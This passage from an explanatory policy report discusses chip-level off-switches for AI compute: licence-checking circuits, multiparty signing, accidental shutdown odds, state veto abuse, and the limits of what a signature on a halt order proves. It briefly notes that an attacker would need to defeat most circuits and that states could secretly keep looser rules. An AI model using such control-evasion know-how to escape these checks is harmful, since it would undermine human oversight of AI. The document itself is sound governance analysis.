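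*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature before allowing a certain amount of work. Each request uses a new number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip.

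Petrie's chips need continuing permission to run, so authorisers can halt them by not signing, whereas a provider's staff normally need an order to stop a workload. To protect against stolen keys, he suggests requiring several independent parties to sign. The chips would then shut down accidentally if signatories could not be reached.

If licences were renewed daily, with only one attempt each and an illustrative 0.86 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 96 percent. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps for days, to restore communication or even carry new licences to the data centre on a storage device. But a halt may then take days to begin, which is too slow a response to an attack on a power grid.

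*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have one central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, issue the licences. This is simpler and faster but gives that authority all the power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers control by several parties, which it likens to distributing a veto.

A state could abuse a veto over rule changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a scheme in which several major states must all approve changes to the rules on each other's chips. If the rules expired every three months and one state refused to sign new ones, every chip would lock. The paper proposes letting a majority extend the existing rules. But a few states could then secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres while everyone else adopted stricter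 ones, so the majority must be large enough to make that difficult.

By April 2026, nobody had built a working version of multiparty control for AI training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated it "speculative". It was still unclear who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys and what would happen if one did not respond. Ansari also cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A law passed soon would have to rely on providers' software and staff for most of that time.

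### What a signature proves

Digital signatures and a public ledger would not have stopped the Riverside County wiretaps, because the judge had approved them. Published totals might have led somebody to ask why one judge was approving so many, but a person would still have had to read the applications to find out whether each tap was justified.

An order to halt a model can also be properly approved and still be wrong. Suppose the judge, CISA and the regulator all sign an order to stop a model because they believe it is attacking a power grid, when in fact a criminal is using stolen accounts. The order is a mistake even though every signature is valid and the log is complete. Checking whether the signers were right requires evidence about the attack, because the signatures only prove who approved the halt.
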